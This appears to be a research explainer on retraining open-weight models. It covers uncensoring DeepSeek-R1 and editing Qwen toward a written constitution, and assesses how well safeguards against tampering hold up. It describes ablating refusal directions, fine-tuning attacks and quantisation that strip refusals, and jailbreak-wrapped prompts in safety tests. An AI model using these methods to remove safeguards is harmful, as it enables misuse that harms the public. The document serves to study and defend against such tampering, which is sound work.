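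The model still produced a detailed account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests when the researchers supplied the opening words of its reasoning, so it already contained the information. This version of DeepSeek-R1 is Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with further training, so its failure to answer probably came from fine-tuning rather than from the pretraining text. Removing that behaviour therefore doesn't require teaching the model Chinese history.

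Chinese models also differ widely from one another. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) scored large models from 0 to 100 for political neutrality in *Thomson*, the technical report on a model that Thomson Reuters built from Snowdon. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 31.3, Kimi K3 33.5 and Qwen3.5 51.5. GLM-5.2, also Chinese, scored 91.0, higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 83.8.

### R1 1776

According to Perplexity's announcement of R1 1776, human experts identified about 300 topics that the Chinese government censors. The company then collected 40,000 prompts on these topics in several languages and trained DeepSeek-R1 to answer them. That is far more than the ten examples that removed most of GPT-3.5's refusals, though Perplexity may not have needed so many.

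Perplexity tested the retrained model on more than 1,000 further examples, again in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged how often it evaded a question or gave an overly sanitised reply. The company concluded that the model was fully uncensored and its mathematics and reasoning were about as good as the original's.

A fixed list of questions covers only the topics its compilers thought of, so Rager and colleagues built a crawler that finds the topics a model refuses. The crawler writes the start of the model's answer to get it to list sensitive subjects. It then checks each subject with separate requests and uses the refused ones to search for more. On Tulu 3 8B, a model whose safety training data are public, the crawler found over 80% of the 36 topics the model had learned to refuse. Asking the model directly found nearly as many. On DeepSeek-R1, however, the crawler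 revealed topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party that direct questions did not.

Rager and colleagues ran the crawler on the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. The retraining worked at full precision, but refusals on topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party reappeared when they quantised the model, storing each weight less precisely. They used 8 bits per weight, which cuts the memory for a model of this size from about 140 gigabytes to 70. Many people run large models only in compressed form, so a test of the full-precision version can mislead them about how their copy will behave.

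It is uncertain why the earlier behaviour returned. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, and rounding may cancel some of those changes while leaving the larger patterns from earlier training in place. If so, compression could undo any light change of values, including the political and cultural ones described above. One model is weak evidence for this, but developers can easily check by repeating the test on the compressed version before releasing it.

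It is harder to tell whether the change holds equally well in every language. Perplexity's test set was multilingual, but an average over languages can hide a failure in one. If a test has 100 questions in each of ten languages and the model deflects half of the Chinese ones and no others, the overall deflection rate is only 5%. A failure in Chinese would matter especially, because most of the people affected by the original behaviour would encounter it in that language.

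### Editing Qwen's weights

The researchers made two Snowdon models, Snowdon 1.0 Large from the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and Snowdon 1.1 Small from the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.6. They edited the weights directly and then trained the edited models with DPO.

For the edit, subject experts listed 866 topics in Chinese politics, society and international relations. The team used these to produce 3,934 sensitive prompts and the same number of neutral ones. They recorded the model's activations just before it began to answer, then subtracted the average for neutral prompts from the average for sensitive prompts. The difference is a direction that separates questions the model tends to evade from questions it answers. The refusal direction is found in the same way.

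The edit weakens that direction in the output of selected weight matrices. The change to each matrix is "rank-one", meaning it is the product of one column of numbers and one row. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that takes 8,192 numbers, a sixteenth as many as in the LoRA example at rank 16. The row measures how much of the direction is present, and the column determines what to add to the output to cancel it.

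There are many ways to cancel it. Take the earlier example of the point (2, 1), whose projection onto the arrow (0.6, 0.8) is 2. Plain ablation removes the projection by adding (−1.2, −1.6). But any correction works if its own projection onto the arrow is −2, and some corrections disturb the model's other behaviour less than others. To choose among them, the team estimated the Fisher information, the measure of sensitivity from the curvature theory, for each number in the output. The predicted disturbance is

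disturbance = Σ sensitivity × change²

If the sensitivity is 1 for the first number and 9 for the second, plain ablation causes a disturbance of 1.44 + 23.04, or about 24.5. The best correction, roughly (−2.78, −0.41), reduces this to about 9.3. It removes the same amount of the direction but mostly changes the first number, which has much less effect on the model's outputs. However, this correction is about 40% longer than the plain one, and the sensitivity estimate is reliable only for small changes, so a strong edit could disturb the model more than the formula predicts.

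For any given reduction in evasive answers, the Fisher-guided edit changed the model less than plain ablation did, with a KL divergence from the original model 51% to 80% lower. Chen and colleagues ran 201 trials of each method, varying where and how strongly to edit. The comparison somewhat favours the Fisher-guided edit, as they partly acknowledge. Its search aimed to minimise divergence over many words and a broad set of prompts. The search with plain ablation minimised divergence on a single word over fewer prompts, and its results were then rescored on the broader measure. Some of the advantage may therefore come from optimising the measure used in the comparison, not from the Fisher estimate.

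The original Qwen3.6 refused 98.5% of unsafe requests and Snowdon Small refused 97.8%. Plain ablation that was equally effective against political evasion cut the rate to 73.2%. The direction for political evasion therefore seems to overlap with the one for refusing harmful requests, and a careless edit weakens both. A public version of Qwen with its refusals deliberately removed refused 1.5% of unsafe requests, though it was made by a different process.

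*Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* supports the idea that a model's style or behaviour can be changed without making it less safe. It examines steering vectors, which developers add to a model's activations to make such changes, and which can make the model comply with harmful requests as a side effect. Most of the damage came from one component of the vector that contributed little to the intended change, and removing that component restored safety.

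### Training towards a written constitution

The edit reduces evasion but doesn't determine what the model writes instead. To guide the new answers, the team used DPO with pairs of answers in which the preferred one follows the Public AI Constitution, a written statement of the values a model should follow. According to the Thomson Reuters–Imperial Frontier AI Research Lab's *Publications* page, the constitution builds on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It requires a model to be safe, ethical, impartial, compliant with relevant guidelines and helpful, with safety and ethics taking precedence.

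Subject experts produced some of the pairs by correcting or rewriting a model's answers on topics ranging from mathematics to disputed history. For the rest, three other open-weight models were given the constitution and rewrote Qwen's answers. A language model then screened these rewrites and removed refusals and any that were outdated or vague. Training used each pair once.

The researchers measured the result with PerspectiveBench, a set of 80 prompts they built on disputed geopolitical topics. Five language models grade each answer on six qualities, including how many perspectives it covers and how critically it analyses them, and vote on which way it leans. The original Qwen3.6 scored near the bottom for diversity of perspectives and critical analysis. Both sizes of Snowdon gained about 75 points out of 100, while average accuracy on 18 benchmarks of general ability stayed within a point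 of the original.

The researchers also used PerspectiveBench to choose which version of the model to release, so the published score is probably slightly too high. A gain of 75 points is far too large to come from that choice alone, but the gain depends heavily on the test. On the separate neutrality test in the Thomson report, the large model gained 34 points and the small one 13. The small model had less room to improve because Qwen3.6 already scored 78.5.

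FriendliAI also describes a much larger and stricter test, with 100 adversarial prompts for each of 1,219 policies derived from the constitution. An answer that would count as balanced on PerspectiveBench can fail this test for omitting a qualification about which country's law applies.

### The larger model became less safe

The Thomson report compares Qwen, Snowdon and Thomson on three measures of safety and values. Thomson is Snowdon after much more training, mainly for work in law, tax and journalism. All figures are percentages, and higher is better.

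| Test | Qwen3.5 397B | Snowdon Large | Thomson Large | Qwen3.6 35B | Snowdon Small | Thomson Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political neutrality | 51.5 | 85.3 | 97.3 | 78.5 | 91.5 | 98.5 |
| Adversarial testing | 95.9 | 78.8 | 93.4 | 89.2 | 87.7 | 89.1 |
| Robustness | 66.7 | 42.2 | 60.3 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 56.3 |

Snowdon Large became more neutral but lost 17 points in adversarial testing and more than 24 in robustness. Snowdon Small lost less than two points on either. The 97.8% refusal rate is for the small model, so it isn't evidence about the large model's safety. The lab's publications page reports a safety drop of 0.8 percentage points, but that figure covers only the refusal of unsafe requests.

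The tests also measure different things. The refusal rate comes from harmful requests put to the model without its reasoning mode. The adversarial test has 11,167 cases, many of them disguised or wrapped in misleading instructions, and covers seven kinds of failure. With reasoning switched on, the pass rates were:

| Category | Cases | Qwen3.5 397B | Snowdon Large | Thomson Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
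| Reliable information | 2,700 | 94.7% | 65.2% | 89.8% |
| Professional boundaries | 1,200 | 99.8% | 93.2% | 98.9% |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | 1,077 | 99.0% | 93.1% | 96.0% |
| Privacy | 1,100 | 99.0% | 92.4% | 99.0% |
| Politics | 450 | 97.8% | 72.4% | 93.8% |
| Harmful content | 4,190 | 93.4% | 74.8% | 91.2% |
| Not refusing harmless requests | 450 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.3% |

About 83% of Snowdon's additional failures fall into two categories, reliable information and harmful content. Failures in reliable information include making up facts, making unverifiable claims and accepting a user's false assumptions. Snowdon's overall pass rate was 78.8% with or without the reasoning mode, so the mode doesn't explain the additional failures.

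The "robustness" score is narrower than its name suggests, because it combines only two legal tests. In the first, a user asks for an argument based on a court decision that a later court has overruled, and the model should decline or explain the problem. In the second, the model must identify the facts missing from a legal question. Snowdon Large scored 51.1 on the second test, close to Qwen's 52.7. If the robustness score is a simple average of the two, Snowdon's score on the first must have fallen from about 81% to 33%.

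The retrained model has become more compliant in general. It drafts arguments from precedents that are no longer valid, accepts false premises and answers more harmful requests. Either stage of the retraining could have caused this. The edit may have weakened a broad tendency to push back, as plain ablation did in the small model. The DPO stage may also have made the model more compliant, because the automatically written pairs never had a refusal as the preferred answer. The finished model's scores don't show how much each stage contributed. It is also unclear why the large model declined so much more than the small one, since the two differ in size, Qwen version, Snowdon version and how far their neutrality scores had to rise.

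Thomson's further training recovered most of the lost adversarial score and about three quarters of the lost robustness, though both remain below the original Qwen's. That training included rewards for safe answers and for following instructions under adversarial conditions. It also used the same red-teaming software as the adversarial test, though with different prompts and policies, so training on similar questions may have raised Thomson's score. GLM-5.2 judged the adversarial test, and nobody checked its verdicts against human ones. Chen and colleagues warn against treating the results as a general safety certification.

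### What the value change cost

Three very different sums appear in accounts of this work.

| | Processor-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the values of the large model | 210 | about $1,100 |
| Final training run of Thomson Large | 87,842 | under $450,000 |
| All development of Thomson | not stated | about $40 million |

The $1,100 is an estimate based on the 210 processor-hours used for the value change, at about $5.12 per hour. That rate is the $450,000 cost of the final Thomson run divided by its hours. The 210 hours cover the DPO training and a single entry for a trial of the edit. If that entry covers only one trial, and the search for the large model also ran 201 trials, the total would be about 4,500 hours, or $23,000, which is still only about a twentieth of the cost of the final run.

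The $40 million covers staff, experts, suppliers and all the computing, and Chen and colleagues attribute most of it to reusable research and infrastructure. The company announced this figure, so press reports tend to present it as the price of the model. None of the three sums separates out the cost of having experts list 866 topics and rewrite answers by hand, which may well have been higher than the cost of the computing used to change the model's values.

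The $1,100 also excludes the cost of restoring the model's safety behaviour. Snowdon Large recovered its safety during training that cost hundreds of times as much, though most of that training served other purposes. A targeted repair might be cheap, because ten safety examples were enough to restore refusals in the smaller models that Guo and colleagues had fine-tuned on harmless data.

### Who decides what is neutral

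The standard for judging answers to factual questions is fairly easy to defend. A model that denies a documented event is wrong whoever is asking, and a tester can check its answer against the record. Disputed questions have no such record, so the people who write the training data have to choose what counts as a good answer. Perplexity's experts chose the topics for R1 1776, and the company named the model after the year of the American Declaration of Independence, which does not suggest a neutral point of view.

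One advantage of the Public AI Constitution is that anyone can read and criticise it. Silverman, in *Imperial and Thomson Reuters pioneer technical approach*, reports that experts from several countries devised it. But most of the 14 people who wrote it also worked on Thomson, so largely the same group wrote the standard, trained the model to meet it and built the tests. Using language models to judge PerspectiveBench doesn't fully solve this problem, because a majority vote of five judges reduces random error but doesn't remove any bias they share.

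In the Thomson report, whether retraining improved the model's political behaviour depends heavily on how that behaviour is defined. Snowdon Large rose from 51.5 to 85.3 on political neutrality but fell from 97.8% to 72.4% on the politics category of the adversarial test. One possible reason for the fall is that a model can pass a test for inappropriate political statements by saying nothing, so Qwen may have scored well because of the evasiveness the researchers set out to remove. Another is that Snowdon learned to take sides when a user pressed it. A reader would have to look at the answers to tell which explanation is right, because the scores are consistent with both.

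The range of topics covered also matters. The topics used to edit Snowdon all concerned China, so the edit could not directly correct evasiveness about other governments. For Thomson, experts collected disputed issues from more than 100 countries and used them as a basis for rewards during reinforcement learning. On Turkey's withdrawal from the Istanbul Convention, a treaty on violence against women, the model must not refuse because the topic is sensitive, campaign for a side, or suggest that all of Turkish society holds one view. In one test question about Thailand's marriage equality law, the model is asked which of several countries' approaches is morally correct.

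This kind of balance is hard to reconcile with a constitution based on human rights. The Universal Declaration includes rights to free expression and to take part in government, which some governments reject in practice. A model trained on the declaration can describe such a government's arguments fairly, but it can't be neutral between that government and its critics.

Thomson's technology chief, Joel Hron, described the adapted Qwen as "ethically and politically de-biased and safe to use", according to The Next Web's *Thomson Reuters built its own model on a Chinese open base*. Snowdon Large's adversarial scores make "safe to use" hard to accept for Snowdon itself, and "de-biased" means closer to one published standard. Chen and colleagues invite other institutions to amend the constitution and repeat the process with their own values. A government could use the same process to make a model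 avoid certain subjects, since the edit and DPO work whichever answers the trainer prefers.

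## Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Developers may be able to make a safeguard harder to remove from a model that anyone can alter, but they can't make it permanent. The best results so far come from leaving dangerous material out of the pretraining data. Models trained this way withstood 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on the missing subject, while defences added after pretraining lasted a few hundred steps at most in outside researchers' tests. But filtering the pretraining data seems to work only for specialist knowledge. It hasn't made refusals durable, and the studies described here didn't test political or cultural values.

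### What a durable safeguard has to do

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) defines a durable safeguard as one that is impossible, or significantly harder, to remove by changing the model's weights. Only the second standard is realistic, because enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*). A defence can therefore only increase the data and computing an attacker needs. It doesn't have to increase them beyond what training a similar model from scratch would take, because an attacker with those resources doesn't need the safeguarded model.

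The developer also wants ordinary fine-tuning to stay cheap, since that is much of the reason for releasing the weights. These aims conflict because an attacker and a legitimate user run the same procedure on the same weights, so weights that resist change in general resist both. In the extreme case, overwriting the weights with random noise would make the model very hard to misuse but also useless. A good defence has to block learning in one area without impeding it elsewhere, but the areas overlap. Someone adapting a model for vaccine research needs a lot of the biology that a weapons developer needs.

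### Training against simulated tampering

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, had the developer rehearse the attack before release. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), starts with an ordinary safeguard, such as scrambling the model's internal representations of text about biological weapons. It then fine-tunes a copy of the model on dangerous text for 64 steps, as an attacker would, checks how much the copy has recovered, and adjusts the original so that the next copy will recover less. For dangerous knowledge, they made 750 such adjustments. The objective is:

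minimise: λ₁ × average over attacks of D(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × R(θ)

θ stands for the weights the developer will release, and attack(θ) for those weights after a simulated attack. D is low if the attacked model still lacks the dangerous knowledge. R is low if the unattacked model still predicts ordinary text well and its internal states on that text have barely changed. λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between D and R. The objective has two levels because the simulated attack is a training run within the developer's own training run.

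Calculating exactly how a change to θ would affect the result of 64 later steps would take a great deal of computing. TAR approximates this by calculating the gradient of D at the end of the attack and applying it to the starting weights, as if the attack had added a fixed amount to them.

The choice of D mattered a lot. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's training loss as high as possible, the loss rose sharply in the first few steps and then fell again. For dangerous knowledge, they therefore rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked model would spread its probability over many possible next words. This approach kept working through all 64 steps.

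They tested the result on Llama 3 8B Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They measured dangerous knowledge by the model's score on WMDP, the multiple-choice test used earlier to measure the safety gap, where guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, undefended | With TAR, before attack | With TAR, average after attacks | Other knowledge, undefended → TAR |
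|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

After the same attacks, the biology score rose back to 61.3% with the best of the earlier methods. But TAR also lowered the model's scores on other knowledge by 10.6 points on average, a large loss for a developer whose competitors don't use it. R is calculated on the unattacked model, so it protects what the model already knows. The objective includes nothing to keep the model easy to fine-tune on new subjects.

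TAR did much less for refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, the protected model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

### Repeating the tests

Qi and colleagues took the published TAR model for biology and repeated three of the original attacks five times each, changing only the random seed. In the original tests, two of the three attacks had failed completely and the third had partly succeeded, scoring about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of every attack scored above 60%, close to the undefended model's score. The original figures fell within the range of the new ones, so they had not been misreported, but the original team had run the attacks too few times to see how much the results varied.

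An attacker can keep trying, so their best run matters more than the average. If an attack works one time in five, five independent attempts give a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). The headline results for TAR were averages over many attacks, and most of the biology attacks used the same dataset with different settings. Such an average can look reassuring even when one attack works reliably.

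Other small changes had similar effects. Fine-tuning with standard training software broke the defence more consistently than fine-tuning with the original team's code. An earlier version of the TAR model scored at chance when the tester took its most probable option letter as the answer, but above 45% when it could reply in its usual chat format and a person or another model read the reply. The later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

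TAR seems to have worked largely by making the first few steps of an attack unstable, so training that avoided the instability got past it. Most of the dangerous knowledge also came back when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the model only on biology text that TAR was supposed to leave alone. That text couldn't have taught the model the missing knowledge, so it must still have been in the weights. They also found that a hundred harmless examples largely undid another defence, which trains a model to turn its representations of harmful text into noise.

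They suggest that researchers describe defences the way manufacturers describe safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover other tools or longer attempts. Similarly, a claim that a defence "resists 500 steps of this kind of fine-tuning" is much easier to check than a claim that it is "tamper-resistant".

### Twenty-one models

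A larger comparison reached the same conclusion about refusals. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, against nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering method, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result among those where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that complied with every request but had lost most of their knowledge. For example, Qwen3 8B's score fell from 59% to 18%.

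Hossain and colleagues rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, according to whether answers were compliant, specific and convincing. Every model reached at least 0.74 under its worst attack. The Llama model defended with TAR had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the undefended Llama, but it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, against about 45% for the original. About 8 points of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. They also rebuilt seven defences from their published descriptions and applied them to three models. On both of the post-trained models, four of these defences stayed within 0.04 of the average harmfulness without a defence.

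The defences did better against weak attacks. With at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data, a defence called Booster cut Qwen3 8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, but a pretrained Llama's only from 0.56 to 0.41. The researchers had tuned Booster's settings against this sort of attack, so these figures probably overstate how well it works. Still, a careless company might accidentally use roughly this little harmful data, so a defence that fails against a determined attacker could be worth having if it doesn't weaken the model's abilities too much.

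### Deeper refusals and supervised fine-tuning

Ordinary safety training acts mainly on the first few words of an answer. In the 2024 experiments on opening words, teaching Llama-2 to refuse at later points too did not stop harmful fine-tuning, while limiting changes to the opening words during fine-tuning worked far better. But that defence works only if whoever runs the training applies it. When a customer sends data to a company such as OpenAI, the company runs the fine-tuning and can add a penalty for such changes, mix in safety examples or repair the model afterwards. A person who downloads the weights runs the training themselves and can leave all of this out. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested only defences that a developer can build in before release. A well-meaning user can still choose to apply the penalty, and a company adapting an open-weight model for its own customers has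 good reason to.

Another family of defences is designed so that harmful fine-tuning ruins the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) describes one called SEAM, which trains the model until the gradient for harmful examples points in roughly the opposite direction to the gradient for ordinary ones. Fine-tuning the model to give harmful answers then also reduces its general competence, so an attacker ends up with a model that complies but isn't much use.

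These safeguards protect only against fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues tested SEAM and TAR against other kinds of simple changes, and attack success rates, nearly all of which had been below 10%, rose to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* also reports substantial increases in three models, including one with a self-destructive safeguard and one whose developers had built safety into pretraining. Kuo and colleagues' explanation is that these defences suppress harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them. When they added one of the simple changes to the defence's own training, success rates fell by only 10% to 20%.

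### Leaving knowledge out of pretraining

If a safeguard is weak because it only hides knowledge, the alternative is to keep the model from learning that knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they removed documents related to biological threats from the training data.

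The filter had two stages. A language model compiled a list of terms that suggest harmful content from 24,453 scientific papers, and a text search flagged any document containing at least two of them. A small classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, could then check the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. The strongest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.4% in a final stage with higher-quality text. A weaker version used the classifier only in the final stage, and removed 5.0% there.

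The filtered models scored at about chance on dangerous biology when they had to judge complete answers without seeing a list of options. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, possibly because models learn tricks for such tests. The researchers saw no loss in common sense, language or general knowledge outside biology. But the filter also removed many harmless documents, and a hospital or biology department might notice gaps in the models' knowledge.

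They then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted learning it for more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless data did not undo the effect of filtering, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal activations when they represent a forbidden subject.

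Training on 305 million tokens would take 11 processor-hours and cost $22, at the speed and price used earlier for a model of about this size. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They have more hope that the data will be hard to get. The WMDP datasets and tests, a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous data, cost over $200,000 to make. If the researchers are right, the defence moves the expense from computing to expertise, but nobody has measured how good an attacker's data would have to be.

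A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer given a particular scientific abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. Many models now search the web as they work, so filtering protects best where the information is hard to find or hard to understand without training. No one has yet tested whether a large model that knows no biology is also worse at searching for it, as a person would be.

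The evidence comes from small models that had no post-training and were tested only on multiple-choice questions. Casper and colleagues also report that filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. Developers rarely publish how much they filtered, so it's hard to say why.

### Knowledge and dispositions

Filtering training data has worked much less well for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of a model that other researchers had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and otherwise harmful text. These variants were not consistently harder to corrupt by fine-tuning than models trained on unfiltered data.

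They suspect that the difference depends on how much knowledge a behaviour requires. Making a pathogen takes precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on them can't work them out from a few examples. Being rude takes no special knowledge, and neither does complying with a request, which nearly every helpful answer in the training data already demonstrates. They acknowledge that this is speculation, but it fits how few examples it takes to remove refusals.

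They include following a particular set of principles among these dispositions. On that view, a political or cultural stance would be as hard to protect as a refusal, and probably harder. A developer who wanted to keep a model from ever leaning right would have to remove conservative arguments from the pretraining data, and the model then couldn't explain or even recognise them. Training against simulated tampering could in principle protect a stance without removing those arguments, but it barely worked for refusals, which are much simpler.

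Making values survive fine-tuning may not be desirable, because a method that preserves a developer's values would preserve bad ones as well as good ones. If DeepSeek had been able to lock in R1's evasiveness about Chinese politics, for example, Perplexity could not have trained it away.

### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems, several of which concern the limits of filtering pretraining data. Hacking and defending against hackers require much of the same knowledge, so a filter that removes material on one may remove material on the other. The data come in many languages, and a filter that works in English may miss the same material in other languages. A model might also learn a dangerous ability by combining information from documents that each look harmless. Nobody can yet predict reliably which abilities a model will gain from a given body of text.

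Testing is also incomplete. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it before release by fine-tuning it for harm. Research on durability has mostly considered fine-tuning, but people also compress models, merge them and remove parts of them. R1 1776's refusals returned after compression, which suggests that the effects of these changes should also be tested, even when nobody intends harm.

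*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) argues that there are fundamental limits to how well training can make a model resist fine-tuning, and points towards cryptography and changes to the model's architecture instead. Those ideas are at an early stage. Casper and colleagues note that one form of encryption, which would let a developer release a model that runs only on inputs the developer approves, can so far handle tens of millions of parameters, while the leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more. Meanwhile, attackers are getting more help from AI models. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that if a model can do the engineering needed to remove a safeguard, resistance depends mostly on how much the attacker has to spend.

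Developers can also decide more carefully what to release and when. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu (also known as Z.AI), recommends assessing a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do after fine-tuning. It also describes how Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to selected security partners who examined the model, then to other users through Zhipu's servers, and finally as published weights. Releasing in stages gives a developer time to fix faults, but once the weights are public, the developer has to rely on the safeguards inside them. Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that those safeguards were easy to get past.

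## Customising one model for different countries and clients

A firm that adapts one open-weight model for several countries can make each country's changes with a system prompt, a separate LoRA add-on, a merged copy of the weights or a long further round of training. Only the last needs much computing, so the choice depends mostly on how easily the firm can undo a change and how much it has to retest. European Union law has little effect on the choice, because it assigns responsibility for a modified model mainly by how much computing the modification used, and changing a model's values uses almost none.

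### Four places to put a change

The sizes below are for an 8-billion-parameter model.

| Layer | Who controls it | Upkeep | Undoing it | What to retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Whoever runs the service | Editing text; extra tokens with every request | Delete the text | Answers with the full prompt in place, after every edit |
| LoRA add-on per client | Whoever runs the service, or a client that holds the file | About 100 MB per client; retraining when the base model changes | Unload the file | That client's version, and every combination of add-ons |
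| Merged fine-tune | Whoever holds the merged copy | A 16 GB copy per client | Return to the saved original | The whole model, and again after compression |
| Continued training | Whoever can pay for the training and the text | A 16 GB copy, a large body of text and fresh post-training | Return to the saved original and lose all later work | Everything, including languages and skills outside the new text |

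A system prompt needs no training, but the model has to process it with every request. Processing a 500-token prompt 1,500 times takes as much computing as the 100-example training run in the earlier estimate. Servers can avoid most of this computing by storing the processed prompt and reusing it.

Because each LoRA add-on is a separate file, one machine can apply a different one to each request, and a fault in one client's version doesn't affect the others. But an add-on fits only one set of base weights, and a firm that moves to a newer base model has to train and test every add-on again. Combining add-ons also creates new versions. If the firm loads one for Norwegian and another for a bank, each weight matrix becomes

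W' = W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂

and tests of each add-on alone don't show what the two do together. Three country add-ons and ten client add-ons make 13 files but 30 combinations.

A merged fine-tune works with any software, but the change is no longer stored in a separate file. Only someone who has the original weights can subtract them to find which numbers changed, and even that doesn't show what the change does. Firms also tend to compress full copies to save memory, and compression brought back some of the refusals that Perplexity had trained out of DeepSeek-R1.

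Continued training resumes pretraining on a large body of new text, usually to teach a language. At the speed and price used earlier, training on 10 billion tokens, 40,000 times as many as in the 100-example run, would take about 360 processor-hours and cost about $720. Training on this much text can also overwrite things the model had already learned that the firm did not mean to change.

### What local training has achieved

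Several countries have sponsored "sovereign" models, built at home to reflect the national language and culture. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models in six languages. Two of the models, Typhoon (for Thai) and AI Sweden's Nordic Llama (for the Nordic languages), are especially useful here because their developers made them by further training Meta's Llama 3 8B.

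The researchers asked the models multiple-choice questions from sources such as school exams and citizenship tests. They also had native speakers rate the models' written answers about local customs on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

| Model | Thai questions correct | Norwegian questions correct | Cultural fit, Thai | Cultural fit, Norwegian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
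| GPT-4o | 72.7% | 95.1% | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.1% | 62.4% | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Typhoon | 45.8% | 61.4% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Nordic Llama | 22.5% | 61.4% | 1.0 | 1.8 |

Neither local model showed more knowledge of its own country than the Llama model it came from. Typhoon wrote much more fluent Thai than Llama (rated 3.0 against 1.0), but Nordic Llama wrote less fluent Norwegian (1.3 against 2.6). Nordic Llama's accuracy also fell from Llama's 37.9% to 22.8% on Korean questions, and from 45.9% to 30.3% on Chinese questions.

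Local training can still help. HyperClovaX, which the South Korean company Naver trained largely on Korean text, answered 71.7% of the Korean questions correctly, compared with 56% to 57% for Mistral's and Alibaba's large models and 87.6% for GPT-4o. The human ratings are rough, because only 15 people took part across all six languages. All the models are at least two years old, so today's open-weight models may be much better at Thai or Norwegian before any local training.

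The safety results are more worrying. Chae and colleagues took ten harmful requests and wrapped each in 75 known attack prompts. Llama 3 8B answered 15.6% of the 750 versions. Models from smaller companies that mainly serve a home market answered between 32.2% and 73.6%, and the rates for Typhoon and Nordic Llama were roughly two to three times Llama's. The researchers think fine-tuning damaged the safeguards, but the developers may instead have started with Meta's pretrained version and added less safety training than Meta did. Either way, a public agency that adopted the local model would have got weaker safeguards and no better knowledge of the country.

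### One base model in three countries

A firm might sell an information assistant to public agencies in the United States, Norway and Thailand, and want to run all three versions from one 8-billion-parameter model. It should first test a system prompt for each country, because a prompt is the easiest change to undo. Naming Jordan in the prompt was enough to move GPT-4o's survey answers most of the way to those of Jordanians.

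The American agency may need only a prompt, because the model already writes good English and every round of training could introduce political slant. The Norwegian agency might want shorter answers and the correct names for its benefits. It could train an add-on for this with a few hundred examples written by its own staff.

Thailand is harder. If the model writes Thai as badly as Llama 3 8B did, no prompt will fix it. The record of Typhoon and Nordic Llama suggests that the firm should look for a base model that already writes good Thai before trying to teach one. Thailand also makes it a crime to insult the monarchy, so the agency will probably want the assistant to decline some questions. That restriction belongs in the Thai prompt or in a separate filter, where the firm can show the user a notice and change the rule when the law changes. If the firm trained it into weights that all three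 countries share, the assistant might also be reluctant to discuss Norway's king with Norwegian users.

The base model and two add-ons take up about 16.2 gigabytes, compared with 48 for three merged copies. As before, people cost far more than computing. If a native speaker reads 300 answers for each country at three minutes an answer, the reading takes 45 hours for the three countries, and the firm has to pay for it again whenever it replaces the base model.

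### When the developer keeps the weights

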